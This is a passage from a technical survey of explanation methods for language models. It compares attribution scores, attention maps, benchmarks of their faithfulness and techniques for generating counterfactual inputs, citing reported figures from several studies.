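Later work has mostly made the method easier to apply. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, proved that gradient times input gives the AttnLRP scores after a few changes to the network that leave its outputs the same. Their code ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to cover any architecture by applying the rules to the record of operations that machine-learning software keeps for computing gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses AttnLRP on forecasting models and averages the size of the scores over many inputs. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the rules themselves lack an attribution for token positions.

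### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common test of an attribution removes tokens in the order of their scores. If the scores are good, removing the highest-ranked tokens first should make the model's output drop quickly, and removing the lowest-ranked first should change it little until many tokens are gone. The area between the curves for the two orders summarises the result. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the highest-ranked tokens first, which is the same as removing the lowest-ranked first and reading the curve backwards.

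Achtibat and colleagues ran this test on LLaMa 2-7b as it predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85 and integrated gradients 4.05. Gradient times input scored 0.18, little better than a random ranking at −0.07. It is weak partly because gradients in deep networks can change erratically between nearby inputs. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input to fix this, but it scored −2.22.

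Like the methods in the previous section, deletion curves rely on unnatural text, and their results depend on what replaces a removed token. The curves also use only the order of the scores, so they can't show whether a token with twice the score had twice the effect.

More surprisingly, exact leave-one-out scores can do worse than AttnLRP on this test. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an area of 3.14 for leave-one-out on IMDB film reviews, against 6.36 for AttnLRP. The test removes many tokens together, so it measures the effect of redundant words, which leave-one-out undercounts. A good deletion curve is therefore evidence that a ranking identifies the tokens that matter jointly, under one particular way of removing them.

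### Tests with a known answer

Testers can instead plant a cue whose importance they already know. A developer could insert a rare token into some film reviews and train a classifier on labels that depend on that token alone. If adding or removing the token then always changes the classifier's prediction, a sound attribution should rank the token first. The malicious instructions that Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted in documents served a similar purpose. Passing this test is strong evidence that a method can find a single decisive cue, but weaker evidence that it works on ordinary text, where a prediction may depend on dozens of weak cues.

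Another check replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and computes the attributions again. If the highlighted words hardly change, the method is responding to the text and not to anything the model has learned, so it can't explain the trained model. Passing the check is only weak evidence for a method, because scores can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

Arras and colleagues used grammar to test attributions against known answers. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. They collected about 29,000 natural sentences, explained the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. Besides the gradient methods and LRP, they tested ALTI-Logit, which splits the logit among the layers and traces the attention blocks' share back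 to the input tokens. The table shows each method's success rate in per cent. Unlike the other two models, BERT fills gaps in a text and sees the words on both sides.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Length of the gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
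| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

The best method changes with the model family. The length of the gradient ties for first on BERT-base but is close to chance on Llama. Larger models of the same families gave broadly similar rankings, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why results differ so much between families with such similar components.

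Their test is weaker in one respect than a test with a planted cue. Grammar determines which word the verb should agree with, but a model can get the verb right for another reason, such as a second plural noun nearby. The test would count an attribution that correctly pointed to that noun as a failure.

The answer key and the scoring rule also need checking. An earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even if the verb belonged to a different one. Arras and colleagues found that using the right subjects raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81, on a measure of how highly a method ranks the subject. They also tried a measure that requires positive scores for the subject and zero or negative scores for every other token. AttnLRP got 33 to 41% on it, below the 50% that random scores would get. They concluded that the measure's assumption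 was wrong, which is reasonable, since other words can legitimately support the right verb form.

### How far the methods disagree

You and colleagues measured how closely other methods agree with leave-one-out on a version of BERT-base trained to classify film reviews. On short sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On the longer IMDB reviews, no method exceeded 0.26. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out would thus give a reader two essentially unrelated explanations of the same prediction.

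The tests also rank the methods differently. On the short sentences, CP-LRP matched leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP had slightly better deletion curves (0.83 to 0.79). On IMDB, CP-LRP had the better curves (6.75 to 6.36), whereas Achtibat and colleagues had found AttnLRP clearly ahead on IMDB with LLaMa 2.

You and colleagues trace much of the gap between AttnLRP and leave-one-out to AttnLRP's rule for softmax, especially in the middle and later layers. When a head's raw scores are large but similar, its attention is spread evenly, and a small change in one score has little effect. Removing the corresponding token could still have a large effect, which an approximation based on small changes misses.

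Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the methods measure different things. But AttnLRP's scores can also depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, which is a fault whatever the method's purpose. You and colleagues consider the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$, which equals 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, halving the relevance at each multiplication gives scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The two networks behave identically on every input, so their behaviour can't justify the difference. Integrated gradients from zero gives 8 to each input in both cases.

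They then built two image classifiers that computed the same function with the multiplications grouped differently, and AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79. Both classifiers used simplified attention without softmax. In a standard Transformer, the softmax prevents this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the fault matters in practice. Integrated gradients' scores for the two classifiers agreed perfectly but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a consistent attribution can still fail to match the effects of removal.

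### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that choosing a method with two popular mathematical properties, completeness and linearity, does not protect against these problems when the user wants to know how the output would respond to a change in the input. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score equals the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

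An example with one input shows why they don't help. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. Model A is $f(x)=x$. Model B's output rises three times as fast until $x=0.5$, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls steadily to 1 at $x=1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for both. But a small increase in the input raises model A's output and lowers model B's, and the user can't tell from the score which model they have. Linearity extends the example to models with more inputs, because if the other inputs contribute nothing, this input must get the same score as it would alone.

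The general theorem treats the user's problem as a test between two hypotheses, such as "raising this input raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the test recognises each case. A user who ignores the model and flips a coin, fair or biased, gets a specificity of exactly $1-\text{sensitivity}$. For any complete and linear attribution, the theorem states that

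$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat the coin.

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the input can vary over an interval around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that interval. Second, the class of possible models contains functions that have any given shape near the input and bend freely elsewhere, as models A and B do. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

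The guarantee also has to hold for the worst model in the class, and a trained network may be far from the worst. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a simple family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong for at least a quarter of the curves. They also trained networks, none of them language models, on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores revealed which direction to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

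The theorem does not apply in several cases. If the model is linear, most methods recover it exactly. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient is reliable by definition. Querying the model repeatedly, changing the input and looking at the output, also works. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and a success rate above 90%.

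The theorem covers only scores that depend solely on the function a model computes. It doesn't cover LRP, whose scores also depend on how the network computes that function, but this doesn't guarantee that LRP's scores are any better.

The guarantee for plain gradients is of little use for text, because nobody can change "Mary" by an arbitrarily small amount. Even the nearest other token may be too far away for the guarantee to hold. Repeated queries suit text better, since one extra run of the model shows what happens if "Mary" becomes "Anna".

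Related theory gives no reason to trust agreement between methods either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores, so two of them may agree because they share assumptions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separately claims that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its argument assumes there are equally accurate models that rely on different inputs, so it applies more to whether a ranking stays the same after retraining than to the ranking for a single answer from a fixed network.

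### Narrow questions

A defender of attribution can reply that the theorem concerns users who want to infer the model's response to any change, and that a method may still answer a narrower question well. Bilodeau and colleagues would partly agree, since they recommend defining the task precisely before choosing a method.

The language-model benchmarks partly support this reply. Arras and colleagues tested the narrow question of which word made a verb plural, and AttnLRP had the subject among its top two tokens in about 88% of cases on both Llama models they used. On questions about a passage of text, Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP's top token lay inside the correct answer 96% of the time for Mixtral 8x7b, a mid-sized open model, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. They concede that a model may also use words outside the marked answer.

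But a narrow question isn't enough to identify the right method. On GPT-2 small, AttnLRP, which someone might pick for its results on Llama, finds the subject 70.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% for ALTI-Logit, and gradient times input does no better than chance. If no benchmark covers the model family or the question, the user can't know in advance how a method will compare with the others or with chance.

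To learn how a single word affects the prediction, deleting or replacing it is a more direct test than gradients or LRP. Gradients and LRP are more useful when a prompt has thousands of tokens and testing each one would take too long. One backward pass can produce a shortlist, and a few dozen extra runs can measure what happens when the shortlisted tokens change. Those runs reveal tokens that don't belong on the list, but they can't recover one that the ranking missed. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP's top two tokens left out the verb's subject in about 12% of the sentences.

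## What attention weights explain and what they leave out

Attention weights take less extra computation than any other attribution, because the network computes them every time it runs. Reading them requires no altered prompts or backward pass. But the weights don't show what a head copied or what the rest of the network did with it. Even if a head puts most of its weight on "Mary" just before the model writes "Mary", that weight alone doesn't establish that the prediction came from there, though it may seem to.

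### What an attention map shows

An attention map is a grid with a row for each position and a column for each position it can read from. In the Mary and John prompt, the last row holds the 14 weights that one head computes at the final "to". Software usually displays them as shading over the words. The weights are positive and sum to one, so they look like shares of credit. Atakishiyev and colleagues say that self-attention helps identify which words matter to a prediction.

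GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so one prompt produces 144 attention maps. Many users average these into one score per word. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, measures a token's importance by its attention weight in the final layer, averaged over all heads.

The weights leave out the vectors they multiply. Suppose a head at the final "to" puts a weight of 0.9 on "When" and 0.1 on "Mary". If the vector it copies from "When" has length 0.1 and the one from "Mary" has length 2, "When" contributes 0.09 and "Mary" contributes 0.2, more than twice as much with a ninth of the weight. The vectors' directions matter too. If these two point in opposite directions, their sum has a length of only 0.11, because "When" cancels part of what "Mary" contributes. An attention map can't show this cancellation, since attention weights are never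 negative.

The word above a column marks a position, but after the first layer the vector at that position can also contain information from other words. For example, earlier heads can copy information from "Mary" into the vector at the second "John". A later head that attends to this "John" may therefore be collecting information about Mary.

Finally, the map omits the feed-forward blocks, which transform the attention heads' output. Phi-1.5 completed the sentence about the ice bear with "Arctic", which wasn't in the prompt, so no head could have copied it. At most, a map could show which words the model used to retrieve it.

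### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the words with high weights are responsible for the output. They mostly used recurrent networks called BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the network bases its answer on the result. The tasks were text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

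Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was around 0.1 with both. These low correlations alone are weak evidence against attention as an explanation, since You and colleagues later found that other attribution methods also disagree with leave-one-out. Jain and Wallace concede that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth, but in their networks the two generally agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either.

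Jain and Wallace next kept the trained network fixed and altered only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little, even when one word had held most of the weight. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", yet the network rated the review equally negative. They concluded that a heatmap can't establish that the highlighted word caused the prediction.

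However, moving the weights did change the prediction when a few words in a hospital record clearly indicated diabetes. And in a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent layer is the problem, because it lets every word influence every vector. If the vector at "was" already contains the gist of the review, the prediction will hardly change whether attention selects "was" or "waste".

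Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the substitute weights. The attention layer and the rest of the network learn together, so replacing one network's weights separately for each text gives the search far too much freedom. Using the same kind of BiLSTM, but only on binary classification, they trained entire rival models to match the original's predictions while making their attention weights differ from the original's.

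This was harder but often possible. On IMDB, one rival had an F1 score (which combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried the same training on question answering and sentence inference but could not produce rivals with different attention.

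Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. Giving every word the same weight lowered F1 on news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960, so altering the weights on that dataset proves little. To test whether attention weights carry useful information about words, they then trained a simpler classifier that processes each word without its neighbours, and set how much weight it gives each word. The table shows its F1 scores with weights from different sources. SST is a collection of short sentences from film reviews.

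| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three of the four datasets, and the rival's were usually a poor one. The weights from ordinary training therefore carried real information about which words matter for the task. But this does not show that a particular prediction depended on the highlighted words. The IMDB rival supports Jain and Wallace on this point, because it classified reviews as well as the original with weights that were nearly useless to another classifier. Its accuracy and heatmaps alone would not have revealed this.

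The two conclusions rely on different definitions of explanation. Jain and Wallace want an explanation to be faithful, and they expect very different attention weights to produce a different output. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. Several explanations can be acceptable at once if they only have to be plausible, though neither side tested plausibility on people. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that equally good alternatives are a problem if the aim is faithfulness.

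### Raw attention in Transformers

Neither result applies directly to today's chatbots. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the early studies largely tested classifiers, not models that generate text. The BiLSTMs had one attention layer just before the output, whereas a Transformer has many layers of heads, so there is no single set of weights to shuffle. Its residual stream also lets information bypass every head.

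In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested last-layer attention on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They blanked out words at random, with probabilities that depended on the score each word received, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In earlier tests of this kind, methods with higher average scores kept more words. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same number of words on average.

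In the first test, words with high attention were the most likely to be kept, and attention did better than random scores on both models (0.46 to 0.37 and 0.49 to 0.43, where higher is better). In the second test, those words were the most likely to be removed, and attention did no better than random (0.51 to 0.50 and 0.77 to 0.78). Last-layer attention thus helps find words that preserve a prediction, but not words whose removal would change it. This weakness isn't unique to attention, since gradient methods clearly beat it on the second test for only one of the two models.

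### Counting the vectors as well as the weights

The obvious repair for the missing vectors is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020. In the invented example, this replaces 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.09 and 0.2. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also take direction into account:

$$c_{i,j}=a_{i,j}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cos(o_i,v_j)$$

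Here $v_j=x_jW_VW_O$ is the vector that the head copies from position $j$, $o_i$ is the output of the attention block at position $i$, and the cosine is 1 if $v_j$ and $o_i$ point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions sum to one over all positions and heads. If the example's two vectors point in opposite directions and no other head adds anything, "Mary" gets about 1.82 and "When" gets −0.82.

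Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared these scores on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They ranked the tokens by each score, set the vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero in every layer, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the text. Raw attention ranked the tokens least accurately, taking vector lengths into account helped, and contribution weights were the most accurate. However, the test favours scores that use more information about the vectors, because it zeroes those vectors and leaves the words in the prompt. The results support using contribution weights to find what an attention block moves, but the scores don't show what happens to that information as it passes through the feed-forward blocks to the logit.

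### Attention sinks

Heads often put most of their weight on an "attention sink", a token with almost no relevant content, usually the first. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token can receive the largest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. In the Mary and John prompt, the first token is "When", and a heatmap that highlights it would suggest that the model chose "Mary" because of that word.

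A common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one. When there is nothing useful to copy, the weight still has to go somewhere, and placing it on a token with a short vector is harmless. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) disputes that softmax is the cause, and traces sinks to a layer that enormously enlarges the first token's vector and gives it nearly the same direction for every input. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found three interacting causes in how that model computes attention scores and processes position. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. The paper also argues that no single mechanism produces sinks in all models.

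Whatever the cause, the weight on a sink depends mainly on its position and on the model, so we learn little from it about why this prompt led to this word. Sinks do have uses in the network, though. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that sinks push individual heads towards nearby tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the sink's vector tends to oppose those of the other tokens, which suppresses the combined effect of many small, unimportant weights. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work with a stronger claim, that sinks carry information about the whole input.

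If readers hide the first token and rescale the remaining weights, a nearly inactive head can appear to attend mostly to the answer. Suppose a head puts 0.9 on the first token, "When", 0.06 on the answer, "Mary", and 0.04 on everything else. After rescaling, "Mary" has 0.6. Contribution weights avoid this problem because they compare each vector with the output of the whole attention block.

### Following attention through the layers

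Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to account for mixing in earlier layers. It averages the heads in each layer, then averages the result with a weight of 1 from each position to itself, which stands for the residual stream. Multiplying these matrices across the layers gives each input token's total influence on the final position:

$$R=W_L\cdots W_2W_1,\qquad W_\ell=\tfrac12\,(A_\ell+I)$$

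Here $A_\ell$ contains the averaged weights of layer $\ell$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose the second "John" attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.6 in the first layer, and "to" attends to this "John" with a weight of 0.8 in the second. Rollout halves both weights and multiplies them, which gives this route from "Mary" to "to" a value of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. It then adds up the values of all such routes.

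In a model where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, this sum favours early tokens. Information from an early token can pass through any of the positions in between, so it has far more routes to the end. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) count 28 routes from the preceding token in a 28-layer model and about $3\times10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back. In their tests, rollout's scores mostly followed position. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each token to the end. On the Qwen3 models, it ranked the tokens exactly from first to last in 383 of 384 prompts.

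Jin and colleagues instead score each token by its single best route. Each step's resistance is one divided by its weight in $W_\ell$, and the best route has the lowest total resistance. A step with a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the total, so a single low weight can keep a route from being the best. The route through "John" in the example has a resistance of 1/0.3 + 1/0.4, or about 5.8.

They tested this on 576 prompts with three Qwen3 models and one Llama model, replacing tokens with others of the same kind and measuring how the answer's score changed. The best-route scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with these changes. That is close to the most a single trial could be expected to show, since the changes from two different random replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. The method beat rollout, attention flow and plain distance from the answer in every planned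 comparison.

However, all of these prompts required the model to find a one-letter or one-word answer in the text, and the best route from the answer token to the final position was almost always a single jump. The result is good evidence that attention can reveal this kind of lookup, but much weaker evidence about predictions that combine several facts or draw on what the model learned in training.

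### Learning which heads to believe

Averaging treats all heads as equally informative, which they aren't. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give the example of a model that had to find a player's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head attended to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. It scores a passage $s$ by

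$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\bar a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\bar a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients $\theta$, AT2 removes random parts of 2,000 training prompts, 32 times each, and fits the scores to the changes in the probability of the answer. That takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but explaining a new answer afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

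AT2 predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods like ContextCite, which need at least 32 runs for each answer. It outperformed gradients and averaged attention, which was especially poor on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked almost as well as those trained on the task itself. AT2 also worked on a reasoning model, where it scored the parts of the reasoning trace that influenced the final answer.

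Attention maps therefore contain much of the information that a reader wants, but no one could read it off a heatmap. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) gives further evidence of this. A small network was given only the amount of attention each reasoning token received from each head, and it learned to predict how likely the rest of the text would be without that token. On 1,000 new maths problems, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the measured values.

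A large coefficient in AT2 doesn't mean that the head caused the answer. A head can attend to the right passage while other components produce the answer, and only an intervention on the head itself can show whether it had an effect. Because AT2 learns from removals, it also shares their weakness, giving low scores to passages whose facts the model already learned in training, even when a head attends to them strongly.

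## Counterfactual explanations: which change would alter the output

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that yields a different output. It shows what the prompt would have had to contain for the model to write something else, whereas scores from deletion, gradients or attention only indicate which words mattered. Anyone who can run the model can check the explanation by running the model once on the changed input and seeing whether the output differs. But this only proves that the edit as a whole was enough. Showing that every part of the edit was necessary, or that no smaller edit would have worked, is harder.

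### The search problem

A good edit is small, leaves natural text and produces the output we want. These three requirements become the three terms of an objective:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')+\lambda\,u(x')+\mu\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')\neq y'\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ the edited one and $y'$ the desired output. The distance $d$ might be the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the prompt. The second term, $u$, measures how unnatural the edited text is, for example by its improbability under a separate language model. The last term adds a penalty $\mu$ if the edited prompt fails to produce $y'$. If $\mu$ is large enough, any edit that fails ranks below any edit that works.

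For the Mary and John prompt, let $f$ return whichever of the two names has the higher logit, and let $y'$ be "John". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This changes one token of 14, a distance of about 0.07, and keeps the sentence grammatical. GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name in such sentences, so its answer should change to "John". The edit suggests that the answer depends on who gives the drink.

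If any output other than "Mary" will do, replacing the first "Mary" with "Anna" is an equally small edit that should work, because the model should then write "Anna". This second edit suggests that the model copies a name from the start of the sentence. Both explanations are correct, but either one alone is incomplete.

Finding such edits by brute force is impractical. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 700,000 ways to replace one token in the prompt and more than 200 billion ways to replace two.

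### Masking and refilling

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, narrow the search by using gradients to choose where to edit and a second language model, T5, to write the new words. They first train T5 on texts from the task. In each text, they mask the 20 to 55% of tokens with the largest gradients and put the text's label in front, so T5 learns to fill the gaps with words that fit the label.

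To explain a new prediction, the method masks the tokens with the highest gradients, puts the desired label in front of the text, and has T5 fill the gaps 15 times. A binary search looks for the smallest share of tokens that must be masked for one of the refilled texts to change the classifier's output. If none of them changes it, the three most promising texts go through another round, up to a total of three rounds.

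On film reviews, the edits always changed the classifier's prediction and altered 17% of the words on average. On multiple-choice reading questions, they succeeded 92% of the time and altered 33% of the words. On the film reviews, masking random tokens instead of choosing them by gradient raised the share of altered words to 26%, and leaving out the labels raised it to 37%.

Changing only the score in one glowing review, from "7/10" to "4/10", switched the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. Ross and colleagues examined 902 very small edits and found that numerical ratings were among the most disproportionately edited tokens. The classifier may therefore ignore the rest of the text when a review includes a score. An attribution could also have highlighted "7/10", but the edit shows that a different score is enough to reverse the prediction despite the praise in the rest of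 the review.

Other edits are harder to interpret because they change several things at once. In one reading question, a classifier had to say how Ann and her children would travel to Linda's home and chose "by train". The letter in the question said that Linda and her husband would meet them at the train station. MiCE replaced "the train station" with "your home on foot", which changed the answer to "on foot", but it also turned "Our town is small" into "Our house is small". The change from "town" to "house" looks irrelevant, but we can't tell from the flipped answer whether it was. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their search does not guarantee that every part of an edit is necessary. A user can check by undoing parts of the edit and running the model again. Counting "your home", "on foot" and "house" as three changes leaves only six smaller combinations to test.

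A small edit that changes the output is also rarely the only one. For 76 film reviews, people had written edits that changed the classifier's output. They changed 15% of the words on average and MiCE changed 18%, but MiCE edited only about 30% of the words that the people had edited. This difference does not count against MiCE, because the people were trying to change the review's true meaning rather than explain the classifier.

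MiCE is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per film review, and it needs the model's gradients.

### Rewriters that don't need gradients

*Polyjuice* (Wu et al., 2021) is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and edited sentences to rewrite a new sentence in a way the user requests. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) uses eight of Polyjuice's edit types, including negating a sentence, changing a quantifier and shuffling phrases. Polyjuice users can also mark where the edit should go. For the Mary and John prompt, one could blank out the second "John", collect several rewritten prompts and run GPT-2 small on each.

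The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that Polyjuice writes its edits without using the model being explained. The user then keeps the edits that most change that model's output. Polyjuice can therefore be used on models with secret weights, but if it never proposes a new rating for the film review, filtering cannot reveal that the rating was decisive.

Polyjuice also depends on its training pairs, which, according to *TIGTEC* (2023), don't exist for every classification problem. Its text can need cleaning up, as *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports leftover gap markers in some of the sentences. People still have to label the sentences if they are used as training data, a drawback noted in *AutoCAD* (2022). Explanations don't need these labels because they depend on the model's output rather than the correct answer.

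Prompting a general language model to rewrite the text requires no training pairs. The prompt can include the desired output and an instruction to make a minimal change, but the rewriting model has no information about where the other model's output would flip. Its suggestions therefore need the same test as Polyjuice's, and they may change more than necessary.

### Changing the model but not the luck

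We can also ask what a model would have written if someone had changed the model itself, for example by editing a fact stored in its weights. Running the edited model on the same prompt doesn't answer this, because random sampling alone can produce a different sentence. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the effect of the edit from that of sampling by changing the model while keeping the sampling noise fixed.

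They rely on a known way of sampling. The program adds an independent random number $u_v$ to the logit $\ell_v$ of every token $v$, and takes the token with the highest total:

$$w=\arg\max_{v}\,(\ell_v+u_v)$$

If the random numbers $u_v$ come from the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, each token wins with exactly the probability that softmax gives it. These numbers are then the only source of randomness in the computation.

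Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 3 and noise of 0.2, while "John" has a logit of 1 and noise of 1.5. The model outputs "Mary" because its total is higher, 3.2 to 2.5. If an edit to the model lowers the logit of "Mary" to 2.6 and the noise stays the same, the output is still "Mary". If the edit lowers that logit to 2, the totals become 2.2 for "Mary" and 2.5 for "John", so the edit changes the output to "John".

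If nobody recorded the noise behind an existing sentence, the program draws noise that could have produced it. At each position it first draws the highest total, which belongs to the observed token, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log\sum_v e^{\ell_v}$. It then draws a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and cut off at the highest total. Subtracting the logits from the totals gives the noise. The program then generates a new sentence with the edited model, adding the stored noise to the new logits at each position. If the new sentence is longer than the old one, the extra positions get fresh noise.

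Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of changing a model. They edited GPT2-XL with MEMIT, a method for changing stored facts, to make it place the Louvre in Rome. They also tested an edit that placed koalas in New Zealand, two methods that steer a model's activations, and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. For each, the original model continued the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences. Few of these sentences concern museums or koalas, so a precise edit should leave nearly all the continuations unchanged.

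The MEMIT edits were the most precise, but even they changed the text by 10 to 15%, measured by edit distance. The original Llama 3 called one man a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and after instruction tuning it called him a politician. He was an academic, so both descriptions were wrong. But edit distance exaggerates how many predictions an edit disturbs, because one early change can alter the rest of a sentence.

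They also tested 75 sentences that did place the Louvre in Paris. With the noise fixed, 54.6% of the new versions placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Noise that produced "Paris" tends to produce it again, so the edited model would probably write "Rome" more often with fresh noise. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's foundation moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. The change of founder might follow from moving the museum to Rome, but the new date is hard to justify.

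These results depend on how the program samples. Suppose it instead draws one number between 0 and 1 and looks up the token on a line, where "Mary" occupies the first 0.5, "John" the next 0.3 and "the" the last 0.2. A draw of 0.75 gives "John". If an edit lowers only the logit of "Mary", the three probabilities might become 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. The same draw then gives "the", although the edit did not change the odds between "John" and "the". With Gumbel noise the token would still be "John", because its logit plus noise was already the highest and the edit lowered only the total for "Mary". Both programs produce the same probabilities, so no amount of ordinary output can show which counterfactual is right. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that Gumbel noise is an assumption, and defend it because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice.

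The noise can also stay fixed while the prompt changes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this with student writing. It changes the score in the prompt and replays the recorded noise to produce a version that fits the new score but stays close to the original text.

### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

The simplest way to get a counterfactual is to ask the model that made the prediction. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, give the example of a model that judges a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 to be at high risk of heart disease. If a doctor asks what would have changed its answer, the model might reply that it would have predicted low risk at a pressure of 110. The doctor learns something wrong about the model if this is false, and very little if it is true but 130 would also have been enough.

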